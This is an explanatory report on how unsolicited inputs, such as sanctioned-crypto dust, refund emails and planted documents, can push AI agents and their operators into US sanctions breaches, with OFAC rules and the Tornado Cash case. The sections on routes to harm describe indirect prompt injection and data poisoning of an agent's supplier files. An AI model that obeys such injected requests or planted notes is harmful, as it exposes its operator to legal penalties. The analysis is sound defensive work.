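# Forcing AI Agents into Rule Violations with Unsolicited Inputs

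## How can something an agent never asked for put it in breach of a rule?

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to take actions, such as sending payments or messages, without a person approving each one. Its operator is the person or firm that deploys it and sets its permissions. Agents have inboxes, payment accounts and document stores, and people the operator has never dealt with can often put things into them. An unsolicited input is anything that reaches an agent without the agent or its operator asking for it. Most such inputs are junk, but a few can put the agent or its operator in breach of a law or policy, and an outsider may send them for that purpose.

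Suppose an American market-research firm runs an agent that buys data online, with an inbox for invoices and a wallet holding $200 in USDC, a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency whose issuer pegs it to the dollar). The wallet receives a few cents' worth of cryptocurrency from an address on the SDN List, the US government's list of people and entities whose property US persons must freeze. Sending people tiny amounts they did not ask for is known as dusting. An hour later, a stranger emails the agent, says the transfer was a mistake, and asks for the money back.

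The invented firm faces a real legal problem. *So Your AI Agent Sent Stablecoin to an Iranian Wallet* (Enzer, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) explains that US persons must freeze and report any property that comes into their possession if a sanctioned party has an interest in it. The report goes to the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that runs most US sanctions, and OFAC can impose civil penalties regardless of knowledge or intent. The paper, written by lawyers, is about an agent that pays a sanctioned wallet. Here the money comes in instead, so the firm may owe OFAC a report before its agent has done anything. If the agent then agrees to refund the stranger, it may well make a prohibited payment too.

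### Agents, wallets and addresses

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes current agents as software that takes instructions in ordinary language, interprets them with one or more large language models, plans its steps, and calls tools that connect it to outside resources. These agents often have a memory, or at least a session history. The operator's instructions and a stranger's email both reach the model as text, and the model can mistake one for the other.

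*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agents that trade and pay, grades agents on four levels by how much they do alone. At Level 0 the agent only advises. At Level 1 it carries out pre-approved types of transaction and people handle the exceptions. At Level 2 it acts within a policy and people review its work periodically. At Level 3 people set only high-level goals and constraints. The research firm's agent would be at about Level 2. The level matters a good deal for the stranger's email, because at Level 0 the stranger would also have to fool a person. It matters much less for the sanctioned cents, which would have arrived in the wallet whether an agent or a person was managing it.

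A cryptocurrency wallet is software that manages the keys to an address on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. The blockchain records how much each address holds. The private key is a long secret number that determines the public key, which in turn determines the address. Whoever has the private key can sign transfers out of the address. Some agents control the private key directly and others have delegated authority to sign, as Mao and colleagues note of OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents. In a custodial wallet, a company keeps the key on the user's behalf.

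Only the sender has to sign an incoming transfer. The network then records it and the recipient's balance goes up, ordinarily with no step at which the recipient can decline. The sender needs only the recipient's address, which is easy to find because the ledger shows the amount and both addresses of every transaction.

A bank can stop or reverse a payment. Marino and Juels stress that a blockchain has no such intermediary and write that accounts can never be frozen, which is too strong a claim for stablecoins. Enzer and colleagues report that Tether, which issues the stablecoin USDT, and US law enforcement froze about $344 million in tokens tied to wallets affiliated with Iran's central bank. But such a freeze only stops the issuer's own tokens from moving. The same address can still send other coins, and the recipient still cannot refuse them.

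### How agents pay, and how many do

Two payment systems come up repeatedly in this field. The first is x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025 and which makes payment part of an ordinary web request:

1. The agent asks a server for something, say a table of prices.
2. The server replies with status code 402, "Payment Required", and states the price, the token and the network.
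3. The agent signs an authorisation for that amount and repeats the request.
4. A go-between called a facilitator verifies the authorisation, puts the transfer on the blockchain and pays the network fee, known as gas.

Hodge (2026) points out in *Who's Actually Paying?* that no human review takes place between the signature and the settlement. According to Base's developer guide *x402 payments*, agents can also use the protocol to receive payments from other agents.

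The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, addresses the separate problem of how a merchant can know that a user authorised an agent's purchase. According to AP2's documentation, signed digital credentials called mandates provide the proof. An open Payment Mandate sets limits in advance, such as a budget and the permitted means of payment, and a closed one authorises a specific amount for a finalised checkout. A matching pair of Checkout Mandates covers the goods. In April 2026 Google added payments with no human present, for instance to buy limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale, and gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for open standards. Because all of these mandates cover outgoing payments, they do not help an operator with incoming ones.

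Counts of x402 payments can overstate independent trade. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported a count by the analytics firm Chainalysis of more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated. More than 87% were for less than ten cents. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million settlements on Base, worth $44.1 million, and found that about 85% were not independent trade. In 21% of settlements, the payer paid itself or the money went round a closed loop, and in another 64% the money stayed within a cluster of linked wallets.

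Hodge, of the analytics company TRM Labs, screened out self-payments and other suspicious flows on three blockchains and estimated that agents accounted for 0.6% to 7.5% of the remaining value. Hodge concedes that the test may undercount agents, because an agent that keeps paying one service the same price looks just like a script. Still, agents spend an estimated $5,000 to $11,000 a month. The headline count is a poor guide to the number of real agents with a wallet to dust, which is probably small today.

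Agents with an inbox and a payment card are spreading much faster. In November 2026, Google opened the task mode of its Gemini app to free users in six countries (Woodward, 2026, *Put Gemini to work for you*). The app has more than a billion monthly users (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*). In the US, the agent can now act on emails that users forward to it and pay through AP2 with tokenised cards, which replace the card number with a substitute code. Earlier in the year, Mao and colleagues still classed AP2 as a research proposal with no widely adopted implementation.

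A card has no public address, so nobody can dust it, but Gemini can spend its users' money and reads emails that other people wrote. Those emails can reach it without being forwarded, because Woodward also announced deeper integration with Google Workspace, which includes Gmail. Gemini sometimes leaves the final click to the user, as Rijo notes, but users can't count on that check for every purchase.

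### Four routes to harm

The sanctioned cents could hurt the research firm through a duty on receipt, a legal obligation that begins when something arrives, whether or not the recipient wanted it. The firm breaches the duty by failing to do what it requires. An agent built only to buy data will probably leave the cents in the balance or spend them with the rest, and tell nobody. It may also spend them quickly. In the Chainalysis data that Grigera Naón reported, the median wallet in late 2025 made its first payment 73 days after its first deposit. By the third quarter of 2026, the wait was down to 18 minutes. Those deposits were presumably the developers' own money, but an agent that spends within minutes leaves little time for a person to notice a stranger's deposit. A legal notice can create a similar duty when its deadline runs from delivery.

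The same cents could also hurt the firm without anyone breaking a rule. Wallet providers and exchanges use screening software that assigns taint to funds, either marking them as illicit in origin or giving the share that is. If an overcautious compliance system freezes the whole account over a few tainted cents, the firm loses the use of its $200 and its agent stops work. Such a lockout could come from the operator's own system or from that of a platform the operator depends on. Wallet owners received sanctioned dust in 2022 and again in 2026, but it is an inference that agents would suffer lockouts in the same way. Enzer and colleagues sensibly advise programming agents to pause transactions when suspicious facts arise and to escalate some of them to a person, but an attacker who wants the agent to stop would try to trigger that pause.

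The stranger's email works differently, because the agent commits the violation itself when it sends the refund, not when it receives the email. If the email contains text that the agent treats as an instruction, the technique is indirect prompt injection, which researchers have tested extensively on working agents. An ordinary-looking invoice that lists a sanctioned party's address for payment may also be enough, since it misleads the agent about who the payee is without injecting any instruction. Civil liability does not depend on intent, so the operator cannot use the deception as a defense, although OFAC does consider whether controls were in place.

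In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in a model's training data, an agent's memory or its document store to change what the agent does later. For example, someone might add a note to a firm's supplier files falsely stating that a payee has already passed sanctions screening. Weeks later, the agent looks up the payee, finds the note and pays, and by then few people would think to connect the payment with the note. The boundary with prompt injection is blurred because a planted document can also contain instructions, but the two can usefully be distinguished by whether the material affects the current task or stays in storage until a later task retrieves it.

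One way to tell the routes apart is by what happens if the agent does nothing. Doing nothing avoids a breach in the case of the stranger's email, but it would put the firm in breach of its duty to report the cents. An operator therefore cannot solve the whole problem by telling an agent to ignore whatever it did not request.

The difference also affects how well ordinary security analysis fits. Mao and colleagues count regulatory compliance among their five dimensions of threat, and they derive attacks by asking whether a compromise in one layer of a system, such as the model's reasoning or its tools, could cause harm in another. That method suits prompt injection and data poisoning. But a firm can breach a duty that arises on receipt without any compromise, even when the wallet, the network and the agent all work as their designers intended.

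### Who would do this

In all four cases, the attacker is an outsider with no password, private key or account on the operator's systems. The attacker can only send things or leave them where the agent will find them.

Unsolicited payments cost little to send, and unsolicited emails cost even less. Ling and colleagues put the gas for all 136.7 million settlements in their study at about $355,583, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. At that rate, sending one cent to each of the 491,587 paying addresses they counted would cost about $6,200, including the cents themselves, which make up most of the total.

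The attacker can also often stay anonymous. As Marino and Juels describe, an address requires only a pair of keys, one person can create many addresses, and mixing services obscure where money came from. Pseudonymity gives the target some protection too, because an address does not include its owner's name. But it gives little protection to anyone who sells to agents, because Coinbase's open catalogue of x402 services lists the address where each seller takes payment. Ling and colleagues traced the catalogue's 25,163 listings on Base to 811 distinct addresses.

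Unlike sending an email, dusting with sanctioned funds requires access to such funds, either by controlling a sanctioned address or by passing money through a sanctioned service. Doing so is legally risky. People outside the US can violate US sanctions by causing a US person to violate them, according to Enzer and colleagues. How much that deters an attacker depends on the chance of being identified.

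The motives are conjecture. Someone might do it to harass an operator, or to protest sanctions or AI agents. A competitor might want to disable a rival's agent during a busy week. An extortionist might threaten to keep sending tainted funds until the operator pays, though the operator would have little reason to trust an anonymous sender's promise to stop. For sabotage or extortion, a lockout looks like the most useful of the four routes, because the damage is immediate and the attacker may be able to see on the public ledger that the agent's payments have stopped. A breached reporting duty is much less reliable, because it hurts the operator only if OFAC learns of the breach and decides to act.

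## What must a US person do on receiving property from a sanctioned party?

A US person who receives property in which a sanctioned party has an interest must freeze it, report it to OFAC within 10 business days and keep it frozen until OFAC permits its release or the sanctions end. Sending it back is prohibited. According to OFAC Lawyer's *Is there a dollar limit that triggers OFAC regulations*, the regulations generally apply whatever a transaction is worth, so the research firm must report even the few cents it received.

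### Who has to act, and when a sanctioned party has an interest

US persons are US citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States. The reporting rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations*, which cover all of OFAC's sanctions programmes. They apply to every US person with blocked property in their "possession or control", not just banks. OFAC's FAQs, *Questions on Virtual Currency*, add that the obligations are the same for digital currency as for ordinary money.

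A lawyer or other representative may file the report, but whoever holds the property remains primarily responsible. A second holder is excused only if it knows that someone else has already reported the same property. For a cryptocurrency wallet, the holder is presumably whoever controls the private key. If the research firm used a custodial wallet, the company holding the key would probably have to report first, and the firm would be wise to ask whether it had. An AI agent is not a person and has no obligations to OFAC, though how far its operator is responsible for its actions is a separate question.

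"Interest" is a very broad term. The regulations that let OFAC demand information about property cover an interest "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect". A blocked person may still have an interest in property that is formally in someone else's name. In March 2026, OFAC issued an advisory on sham transactions, in which a blocked person appears to give up property but keeps control of it (Money Laundering News, *OFAC Issues Advisory Warning on Sham Transactions*, 2026).

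An entity's property is also blocked if blocked persons together own 50 percent or more of the entity, directly or indirectly, even if OFAC has never listed it. For example, if one blocked person owns 30 percent of a trading company and another owns 25 percent, their combined share is 55 percent, so a US person who receives a payment from the company must freeze the payment.

An operator therefore can't rely on comparing senders with the cryptocurrency addresses on the SDN List. OFAC warns in its virtual currency FAQs that those addresses are unlikely to be complete, and tells anyone who holds property they believe is linked to a listed person to block and report it. Some senders are blocked without being listed. In May 2026, OFAC (2026) confirmed that these include Iranian digital asset exchanges, because an executive order blocks Iranian financial institutions as a class.

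### Blocking: freeze, report and keep records

Blocking leaves the property with its owner but stops anyone from using it. The holder has to:

1. Freeze the property.
2. File an initial report through OFAC's online reporting system within 10 business days from the date the property becomes blocked.
3. File an annual report by 30 September, covering all blocked property held on 30 June of that year.
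4. Keep full records for as long as the property stays blocked and for at least 10 years after its release.

The initial report has to identify the holder, the sanctioned party and its interest, and describe the transaction and the property. It also has to give the date of blocking, the value in dollars, what the holder has done with the property and the legal authority for blocking it. For the legal authority, the filer has to name the sanctions programme, executive order or statute; "SDN" is not acceptable. The filer therefore needs to know why OFAC listed the sender.

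The annual report is easy to forget when the property is worth a few cents. OFAC's *Reminder to File the 2026 Annual Report of Blocked Property* (2026) says that missing the September deadline is itself a violation. Anyone who held no blocked property on 30 June does not need to file. In April 2024, Congress lengthened the limitation period for sanctions violations from five years to ten, and OFAC then extended its record-keeping period to match.

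Under OFAC's FAQ 646, a holder of blocked virtual currency must deny all parties access to it and have controls that allow its release only when OFAC authorises it or the legal prohibition ends. A company with several affected wallets may block each one or gather the blocked currency into a single wallet. It does not have to convert the currency into dollars or put it in an interest-bearing account.

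Orrick's *5 Things to Know About OFAC Sanctioning Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) reads this as permission for a recipient to move blocked funds from its ordinary wallet into a separate blocked account and then report them. FAQ 646 requires freezing only the sanctioned currency, so on that reading the research firm could move the cents to an address whose key its agent doesn't have and let the agent keep spending the $200. The firm or its provider could still choose to lock the whole wallet.

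An Ethereum address has a single ether balance, and the ledger does not mark any part of it as sanctioned. The firm can therefore set aside the right amount, but it cannot identify the particular ether it received.

### Undoing a mistaken block

Screening produces false matches, so an operator may freeze and report money in which no sanctioned party ever had an interest. OFAC says in FAQ 1196 that a holder who blocked property because of mistaken identity, a typographical error or something similar may unblock it and file an unblocking report that cites the FAQ. Alternatively, the holder can ask OFAC for a "Compliance Release" and wait for its decision.

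The first option is quicker but leaves the risk with the holder, who can face civil penalties for releasing property in which a blocked person does have an interest. Requesting a Compliance Release lets OFAC check the facts. OFAC declined to set itself a deadline for deciding such requests in its final rule, *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2024), although one commenter had suggested 30 days.

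Only the person who blocked the property can use these procedures. If an exchange wrongly freezes an operator's account, the operator has to either persuade the exchange to use them or apply to OFAC itself for a specific licence, which is permission for a particular transaction.

FAQ 1196 won't help someone who has received dust that really came from a sanctioned party, because the block is correct even though the recipient may not have wanted the dust. Mistaken blocks are more likely when screening software has inferred that an unlisted address belongs to a sanctioned party than when the sender's exact address is on the SDN List, since OFAC's search tool returns only exact matches for cryptocurrency addresses.

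### Rejecting, and why a wallet can't do it

Some transactions are prohibited even though they involve no property to freeze. Alston & Bird's *OFAC Business Rejected Due to Sanctions* (2019) gives the example of a US manufacturer that receives an order for goods to be shipped to Iran. The manufacturer must reject the order and report it to OFAC within 10 days (the regulation specifies business days). It holds no blocked property, so it does not have to file an annual report.

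The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports of rejected transactions* requires a report to contain much the same information as a blocking report. The filer only has to include the information available when it rejected the transaction. "Transaction" includes wire transfers, cheques, foreign exchange, and sales or purchases of goods or services. OFAC confirmed in the Federal Register (2024) that the duty to report applies to all US persons, and noted that businesses outside finance had filed few of these reports compared with financial institutions.

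The choice between blocking and rejecting suits a bank because a wire transfer arrives as an instruction, which the bank can screen before crediting anyone. The bank holds the money in a blocked account if a blocked person has an interest in it, and declines to process the transfer if it is prohibited for some other reason.

The owner of an ordinary blockchain address cannot refuse an incoming transfer, because receiving one doesn't require a signature. The money is already in the wallet by the time the research firm or its agent can screen the transfer, and the only way to "reject" it is to sign a new transfer back to the sender.

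A US person may not return blocked property without authorisation, because returning it is a new transfer. OFAC prohibits "transferring, paying, exporting, withdrawing, or otherwise dealing in" a blocked person's property. The stranger's request for a refund is therefore dangerous, since granting it would be a violation even if the stranger's story were entirely true. An agent trained to be helpful may well see returning a mistaken payment as ordinary good manners.

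The mismatch is arguably worse when the sender is off limits but not blocked. Suppose the ether comes from a resident of Iran who is on no list and has no link to a blocked person. According to OFAC's 2026 reminder, a restricted account belonging to such a person is not blocked property, so the firm may have nothing to block. Rejection looks like the right category, but the firm never had a chance to reject the transfer. Sending the ether back would mean making a payment to someone in Iran, which may need a separate licence. The regulation on rejected transactions was written for people who refuse a transaction, and it is unclear what it requires of someone who could not refuse. The sensible course is to leave the ether untouched and ask OFAC's compliance hotline, as OFAC recommends in FAQ 646 for doubts about whether to block.

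### What OFAC said about dust

OFAC's most direct guidance on unsolicited cryptocurrency was FAQ 1078, released on 13 September 2022, according to the reprint in Crowdfund Insider's *US Department of Treasury, Office of Foreign Assets Control, Posts FAQ*. A month earlier, OFAC had sanctioned the mixing service Tornado Cash, and someone then used it to send small, unsolicited amounts of cryptocurrency to other people's wallets ("dusting"). Orrick (2022) reported that OFAC amended the FAQ that November.

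Blockworks' *OFAC Opens Door for Tornado Cash Users to Potentially Withdraw Funds* quotes OFAC's answer on whether recipients had to report the dust: "Technically, OFAC's regulations would apply to these transactions". But if the dust had no sanctions connection besides Tornado Cash, OFAC would not prioritise enforcement against recipients who filed their initial or annual reports late.

The leniency covered only delays in reporting. Ropes & Gray pointed out that recipients still had to file and might need a licence to do anything with the money. The FAQ did not protect anyone who spent the dust, or anyone whose dust also had a link to, for example, a listed North Korean hacking group. The FAQ described OFAC's enforcement priorities but did not make late reports lawful. OFAC could still take enforcement action, and could change its priorities at any time.

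The FAQ also rested on a debatable view of property, since a sender who gives money away for good may no longer have an interest in it. TURBOFAC, a research service on sanctions law, observes that OFAC appeared to treat the dust as property in which Tornado Cash had an interest even after it reached a US person's wallet, and calls this a "notable and unusual" determination. A recipient of dust from another sanctioned source could argue that the sender had given up its interest completely.

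Relying on that argument would be risky. *A Whirlwind of Change* (Greenbacker, Hutchison et al., 2025) explains that sanctions of this kind also prohibit US persons from receiving funds from a blocked person. The recipient therefore could not simply treat the money as a gift. Freezing and reporting a few cents is a small burden compared with the risk of a violation.

FAQ 1078 no longer appears to be in effect. After a federal appeals court ruled against the Tornado Cash sanctions in November 2024, TURBOFAC predicted that OFAC would remove or amend it. OFAC (2025) took Tornado Cash off the SDN List on 21 March 2025 and unblocked its property. A week later, Greenbacker and colleagues described a companion entry, FAQ 1095, as "recently removed". By July 2026, OFAC's published cyber-related FAQs had no entries on Tornado Cash.

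After the delisting, people who still held Tornado Cash dust could use it without a licence, and under the 2024 rule they did not have to file an unblocking report. The delisting changed nothing for recipients of dust from other sanctioned parties. Tornado Cash's co-founder Roman Semenov remained on the SDN List with eight Ethereum addresses, and Greenbacker and colleagues note that other mixers, such as Blender.io and Sinbad.io, were still sanctioned.

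No general rule for dust seems to have replaced the FAQ. In November 2026, OFAC's *Sanctions Related to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, the main page for that programme, still listed the agency's 2021 guidance for the virtual currency industry but nothing on dusting. OFAC probably withdrew FAQ 1078 because its subject no longer applied, not because it wanted to treat recipients of dust more strictly. Even so, an operator who receives dust from a sanctioned address has only the general rules to follow. The old FAQ is at most a hint about how OFAC might use its discretion.

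### Penalties

Civil liability for sanctions violations is strict. The penalty provision in the Code of Federal Regulations applies to any person who violates the rules or causes a violation, and it does not mention knowledge or intent. Criminal liability requires wilfulness and carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Receiving dust without noticing it is therefore not a crime, but an operator who recognises blocked money and tells the agent to spend it anyway could face criminal penalties.

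The maximum civil penalty under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most US sanctions, is $377,700 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. OFAC's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) set the dollar figure in January 2025. It normally rises each year, but the 2025 figure still applies in 2026. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* explains that the government shutdown prevented publication of the October 2025 price index, which the adjustment formula needs.

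Nobody should expect a $377,700 fine for a few cents of dust. OFAC's enforcement guidelines start from a base amount that depends on whether the case is "egregious" and whether the violator disclosed it voluntarily:

| Type of case | Disclosed voluntarily | Not disclosed voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious, transaction under $1,000 | Half the transaction value | $1,000 |
| Egregious | Half the statutory maximum | The statutory maximum |

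OFAC generally reduces the penalty for a first violation by up to 25 percent. It can also close a case with no action or send a cautionary letter. It considers how much the violation benefited the sanctioned party, and someone who receives dust and leaves it alone has given the sender no benefit.

Whether a case is egregious depends mainly on whether the violator acted wilfully or recklessly and on what the violator knew. Under the guidelines, OFAC may ask whether there were warning signs, whether reasonable diligence would have revealed the problem, and whether a business process made it hard for managers to know what was happening. It distinguishes processes designed to keep managers ignorant from those with a legitimate purpose. An unattended agent would usually count as a process with a legitimate purpose, but its operator would still have to explain why nobody checked the wallet.

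Late reports and missing records carry their own penalties, which can easily exceed the value of a dust transfer. The January 2025 rule set the maximum at $3,642 for a report filed up to 30 days late and $7,289 after that, plus up to $1,459 for every 30 days overdue if the report concerns blocked assets. (As of June 2026, the codified text lists slightly lower figures for all of these.) The maximum for failing to keep the required records is $73,011.

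### A dated example

Suppose the research firm's wallet holds USDC, plus 0.05 ether for network fees. On Monday 1 June 2026, it receives 0.1 ether from an address on the SDN List. At an assumed price of $2,500 per ether, the transfer is worth $250. The agent does nothing about the deposit, which an employee notices three weeks later.

| Date in 2026 | What happens or falls due |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 June | The 0.1 ether arrives |
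| Monday 15 June | Initial report due, if the 10 business days run from arrival |
| Monday 22 June | The employee notices, and the firm freezes the ether |
| Tuesday 30 June | The firm still holds the ether, so it must file an annual report |
| Tuesday 7 July | Initial report due, if the 10 business days run from the freeze |
| Wednesday 30 September | Annual report due |

The two dates for the initial report come from two official wordings. Under the regulation, the deadline runs from "the date that property becomes blocked". Sanctioned property ordinarily becomes blocked by force of law when it comes into a US person's possession. On that reading, the report would already have been a week late by the time anyone at the firm knew about the ether. In OFAC's FAQ on reporting, the deadline runs from "the date of the action", which could mean the day the firm froze the ether. FAQ 646 likewise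 describes a US person's duties once they determine that they hold currency they must block.

It is safer to assume the earlier date, because the regulation is binding law and the FAQs are guidance. FAQ 1078 also mentioned delayed reports from people who had received dust. Some of them presumably hadn't noticed it, and fewer of their reports would have been late if the time to report had started only when they noticed. If the earlier date applies, the firm should file on 22 June or as soon afterwards as it can. The maximum fine for being a week late would be $3,642, though a cautionary letter or no action seems more likely for a first lapse involving $250.

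Before filing, the firm could move the blocked 0.1 ether to a separate address that the agent cannot use, paying the network fee from its own 0.05 ether so that the full 0.1 stays blocked. It should describe the move in the initial report, because holders normally have to report transfers of blocked property and the exception for moves between blocked accounts mentions only financial institutions.

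If the facts were the same except that on 10 June the agent exchanged all 0.15 ether for USDC to tidy its balances, the firm would have dealt in blocked property as well as reporting it late. It would be strictly liable even though nobody at the firm knew where the ether came from. If the firm disclosed the exchange before OFAC or another government agency discovered it, the base penalty would be $125. If OFAC found out another way, the base penalty would be $1,000, or perhaps $750 after the reduction for a first violation.

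If the agent never touched the ether, the firm must keep holding it until OFAC delists the sender or grants a licence to release it. The firm must file another annual report in September 2027 and every September after that, provided it still held the ether on 30 June of that year. The ten-year record-keeping period begins only after the delisting or licence.

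## What happened when wallets were sent sanctioned funds?

In August 2022, someone sent ether to more than 600 addresses through Tornado Cash, a mixing service that OFAC had just sanctioned. In August 2026, about 12,000 tiny transfers from a wallet linked to the sanctioned exchange HTX reached addresses at another exchange, Kraken. Both times, the recipients' most immediate trouble came from compliance software at companies they used, not from a government.

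### The Tornado Cash dusting of 2022

Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that makes payments hard to trace. *Van Loon v. TREA* (Willett, 2024) explains that a user deposits a set amount of ether, say 100, into a "pool" for deposits of that size and receives a secret key. Whoever has the key can later withdraw 100 ether to any address. If enough people use the pool, an onlooker can't match withdrawals to deposits. In 2020, the developers permanently gave up their power to change or remove the pools.

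On 8 August 2022, OFAC put Tornado Cash on the SDN List because the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking group, had used it to launder stolen cryptocurrency. US persons could no longer lawfully use Tornado Cash's pools, but nobody could turn the pools off. The person making a withdrawal chooses the receiving address, so anyone who had some ether and wasn't deterred by the sanctions could now send a stranger money from a sanctioned source.

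An attacker could legally buy ether on an ordinary exchange and pass it through a Tornado Cash pool, and an American recipient would then have to freeze and report it. According to the Blockchain Association (2023), an industry group, OFAC's own analysis of Tornado Cash and similar tools found that more than 75 percent of the funds were licit.

News outlets were reporting such transfers by the next day. The recipients included the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal and the television host Jimmy Fallon, according to Coin Center's *Complaint* (2022), which opened a lawsuit over the sanctions. Blockworks' *DeFi Web Apps Block Users Hit by Tornado Cash ‘Dust Attack’* reported that the security firm PeckShield had counted more than 600 addresses. Some belonged to exchanges, and one to Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong. The anonymous sender's choice of targets suggests a prank or a protest,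 since someone who wanted to do damage quietly would probably have avoided celebrities.

By Friday 12 August, the dust was getting people blocked from cryptocurrency websites. Justin Sun, the founder of the Tron blockchain, posted a screenshot in which the website of Aave, a cryptocurrency lending service, rejected his address because of its association with "one or more blocked activities". Anthony Sassano, a well-known Ethereum advocate, said the same had happened to him. The websites of Uniswap and Balancer, two services for trading tokens, reportedly blocked flagged users too.

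Aave was checking visitors' addresses against data from TRM Labs, the analytics company where Hodge works. The data covered every wallet that had interacted with Tornado Cash since the sanctions, including wallets that had only received dust. Aave later said that TRM's data were correct and that its own website had handled them wrongly. It fixed the problem, and Sassano confirmed that the block was gone.

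The blocks applied only to the websites. Aave, Uniswap and Balancer run on programs that anyone can use directly or through another website, and those programs kept accepting dusted wallets. The companies had acted within four days of the sanctions, but OFAC published its guidance on dust, FAQ 1078, about five weeks after the first transfers.

### How much the sender spent

Reports differ on how much each address received. Blockworks gives 0.01 ether, then worth $19.25, while other reports at the time gave 0.1 ether.

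Tornado Cash's design strongly suggests that the amount was 0.1 ether, not 0.01. The mixer's standard ether pools take deposits of exactly 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 ether, and a withdrawal pays out the whole deposit minus any fees. Some users have a third party called a relayer pay the network fee and deduct it from the withdrawal, so some recipients may have received slightly less than 0.1 ether. Fees would have had to take nine-tenths of the withdrawal to leave them with 0.01.

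The sender could have withdrawn 0.1 ether to a wallet and divided it among ten people, but the dust would then have come from an ordinary address. Aave said that TRM flags wallets that have interacted with the mixer's own contracts, so those recipients might not have been flagged. The argument is not quite conclusive, because a later version of the mixer, Tornado Cash Nova, accepted arbitrary amounts.

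Blockworks' dollar figure implies a price of $1,925 per ether. For 600 addresses, before fees, the two amounts give very different totals:

| Amount per address | Value per address | Total for 600 addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 ether | $19.25 | $11,550 |
| 0.1 ether (much more likely) | $192.50 | $115,500 |

The sender therefore probably gave away more than $115,000. Each gift was worth $192.50, which is large for "dust" and nearly as much as the $200 in the invented research firm's wallet.

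The price was high because the mixer's standard pools didn't allow withdrawals of less than 0.1 ether. But someone who controls a sanctioned wallet can send any amount from it, however small.

### Did a court decide whether an unwilling recipient is liable?

One recipient was David Hoffman, a cryptocurrency investor in New York who had published one of his Ethereum addresses so that anyone could pay him. After the Treasury sanctioned the mixer Tornado Cash, an unknown person used it to send ether to that address. On 12 October 2022, Hoffman and three other plaintiffs sued the Treasury in a federal court in Florida (*Coin Center v. Yellen*).

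Coin Center and the other plaintiffs argued that the sanctions had let a stranger "force reporting obligations" on Hoffman by sending him an asset he could not reject. Anyone who wanted to harass him could do the same, and each transfer would create new obligations. They wrote that he faced potential civil and criminal liability "through no fault of his own".

The plaintiffs overstated the criminal risk when they said that receiving sanctioned funds, even unsolicited, was a federal crime, because a conviction requires wilfulness. Hoffman's risk of civil liability was more realistic.

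Dusting also played a fairly small part in the legal argument. The plaintiffs made four claims, all against the sanctions as a whole:

1. OFAC had exceeded its authority, which extends only to property in which a foreigner has an interest.
2. Tornado Cash was software and not a "person" that OFAC could list.
3. OFAC's decision was arbitrary because it ignored important consequences.
4. The sanctions infringed the freedom to associate privately, for instance by donating to a cause.

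The plaintiffs raised the issue of unwilling recipients under their third claim, as one of three consequences that OFAC had allegedly failed to consider. They cited *Robinson v. California*, a 1962 Supreme Court decision that a state could not make drug addiction a crime. They wanted the court to strike down the sanctions and did not ask it to rule separately on Hoffman's obligations to OFAC for the transfer he had received.

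A second group of users had brought a similar case in Texas, and the two cases moved through different courts:

| Date | *Coin Center v. Yellen* (Florida) | *Van Loon v. Treasury* (Texas) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Pending | Trial court upholds the sanctions |
| 30 October 2023 | Trial court upholds the sanctions | On appeal |
| 26 November 2024 | On appeal | Fifth Circuit rules against OFAC |
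| 21 March 2025 | OFAC lifts the sanctions | OFAC lifts the sanctions |
| Spring 2025 | On appeal | Trial court sets the sanctions aside |
| 3 July 2025 | Eleventh Circuit vacates the 2023 ruling | Closed |

The Florida judge, T. Kent Wetherell, rejected the claim about freedom of association because the plaintiffs could still donate money anonymously without Tornado Cash. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Government Blocking of "Tornado Cash" Cryptocurrency-Related Service Was Legal* reprints that part of the opinion. According to CryptoSlate's *Court dismisses Coin Center's Tornado Cash lawsuit against US Treasury*, Wetherell also held that the sanctions were not arbitrary, because there was evidence that Tornado Cash had laundered funds for North Korea.

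The court rejected the third claim, which meant that the risk to people like Hoffman was not enough to invalidate the sanctions. The ruling did not establish that Hoffman was liable, because the case challenged the sanctions and did not seek to penalise him.

Wetherell's reasoning about property could have mattered more to recipients of dust. He found that holders of TORN, a token associated with the mixer, had an "indirect beneficial" interest in the software because wider use of it would raise the token's value. The Blockchain Association objected in a brief to the appeals court that this logic would let OFAC sanction anything from which a sanctioned person benefits. A court that accepted such a loose connection would probably be unsympathetic to a recipient who argued that the sender had given up all interest in the dust.

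The Fifth Circuit took a much narrower view in the Texas case. Judge Don Willett wrote for the court that the government can block only property, that property must be something a person can own, and that software can't be owned if nobody can change it, remove it or keep others from using it. OFAC therefore had no power to sanction the pools.

Willett mentioned unwilling recipients in a single sentence. He wrote that because the pools kept running and a transfer does not need the recipient's consent, "some users may become liable" for transfers they neither knew about nor agreed to. The wording closely matches a passage in the Blockchain Association's Florida brief. The remark is dictum, meaning that the court did not need it to reach its decision and later courts need not follow it. If anything, Willett assumed that an unwilling recipient can be liable and considered this one of the odd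 results of sanctioning software.

The ruling does little for people who receive dust from other sources. Ether in a wallet is certainly property, even if ownerless software may not be, so someone who receives ether from a sanctioned person's own wallet can't rely on the Fifth Circuit's reasoning about the pools.

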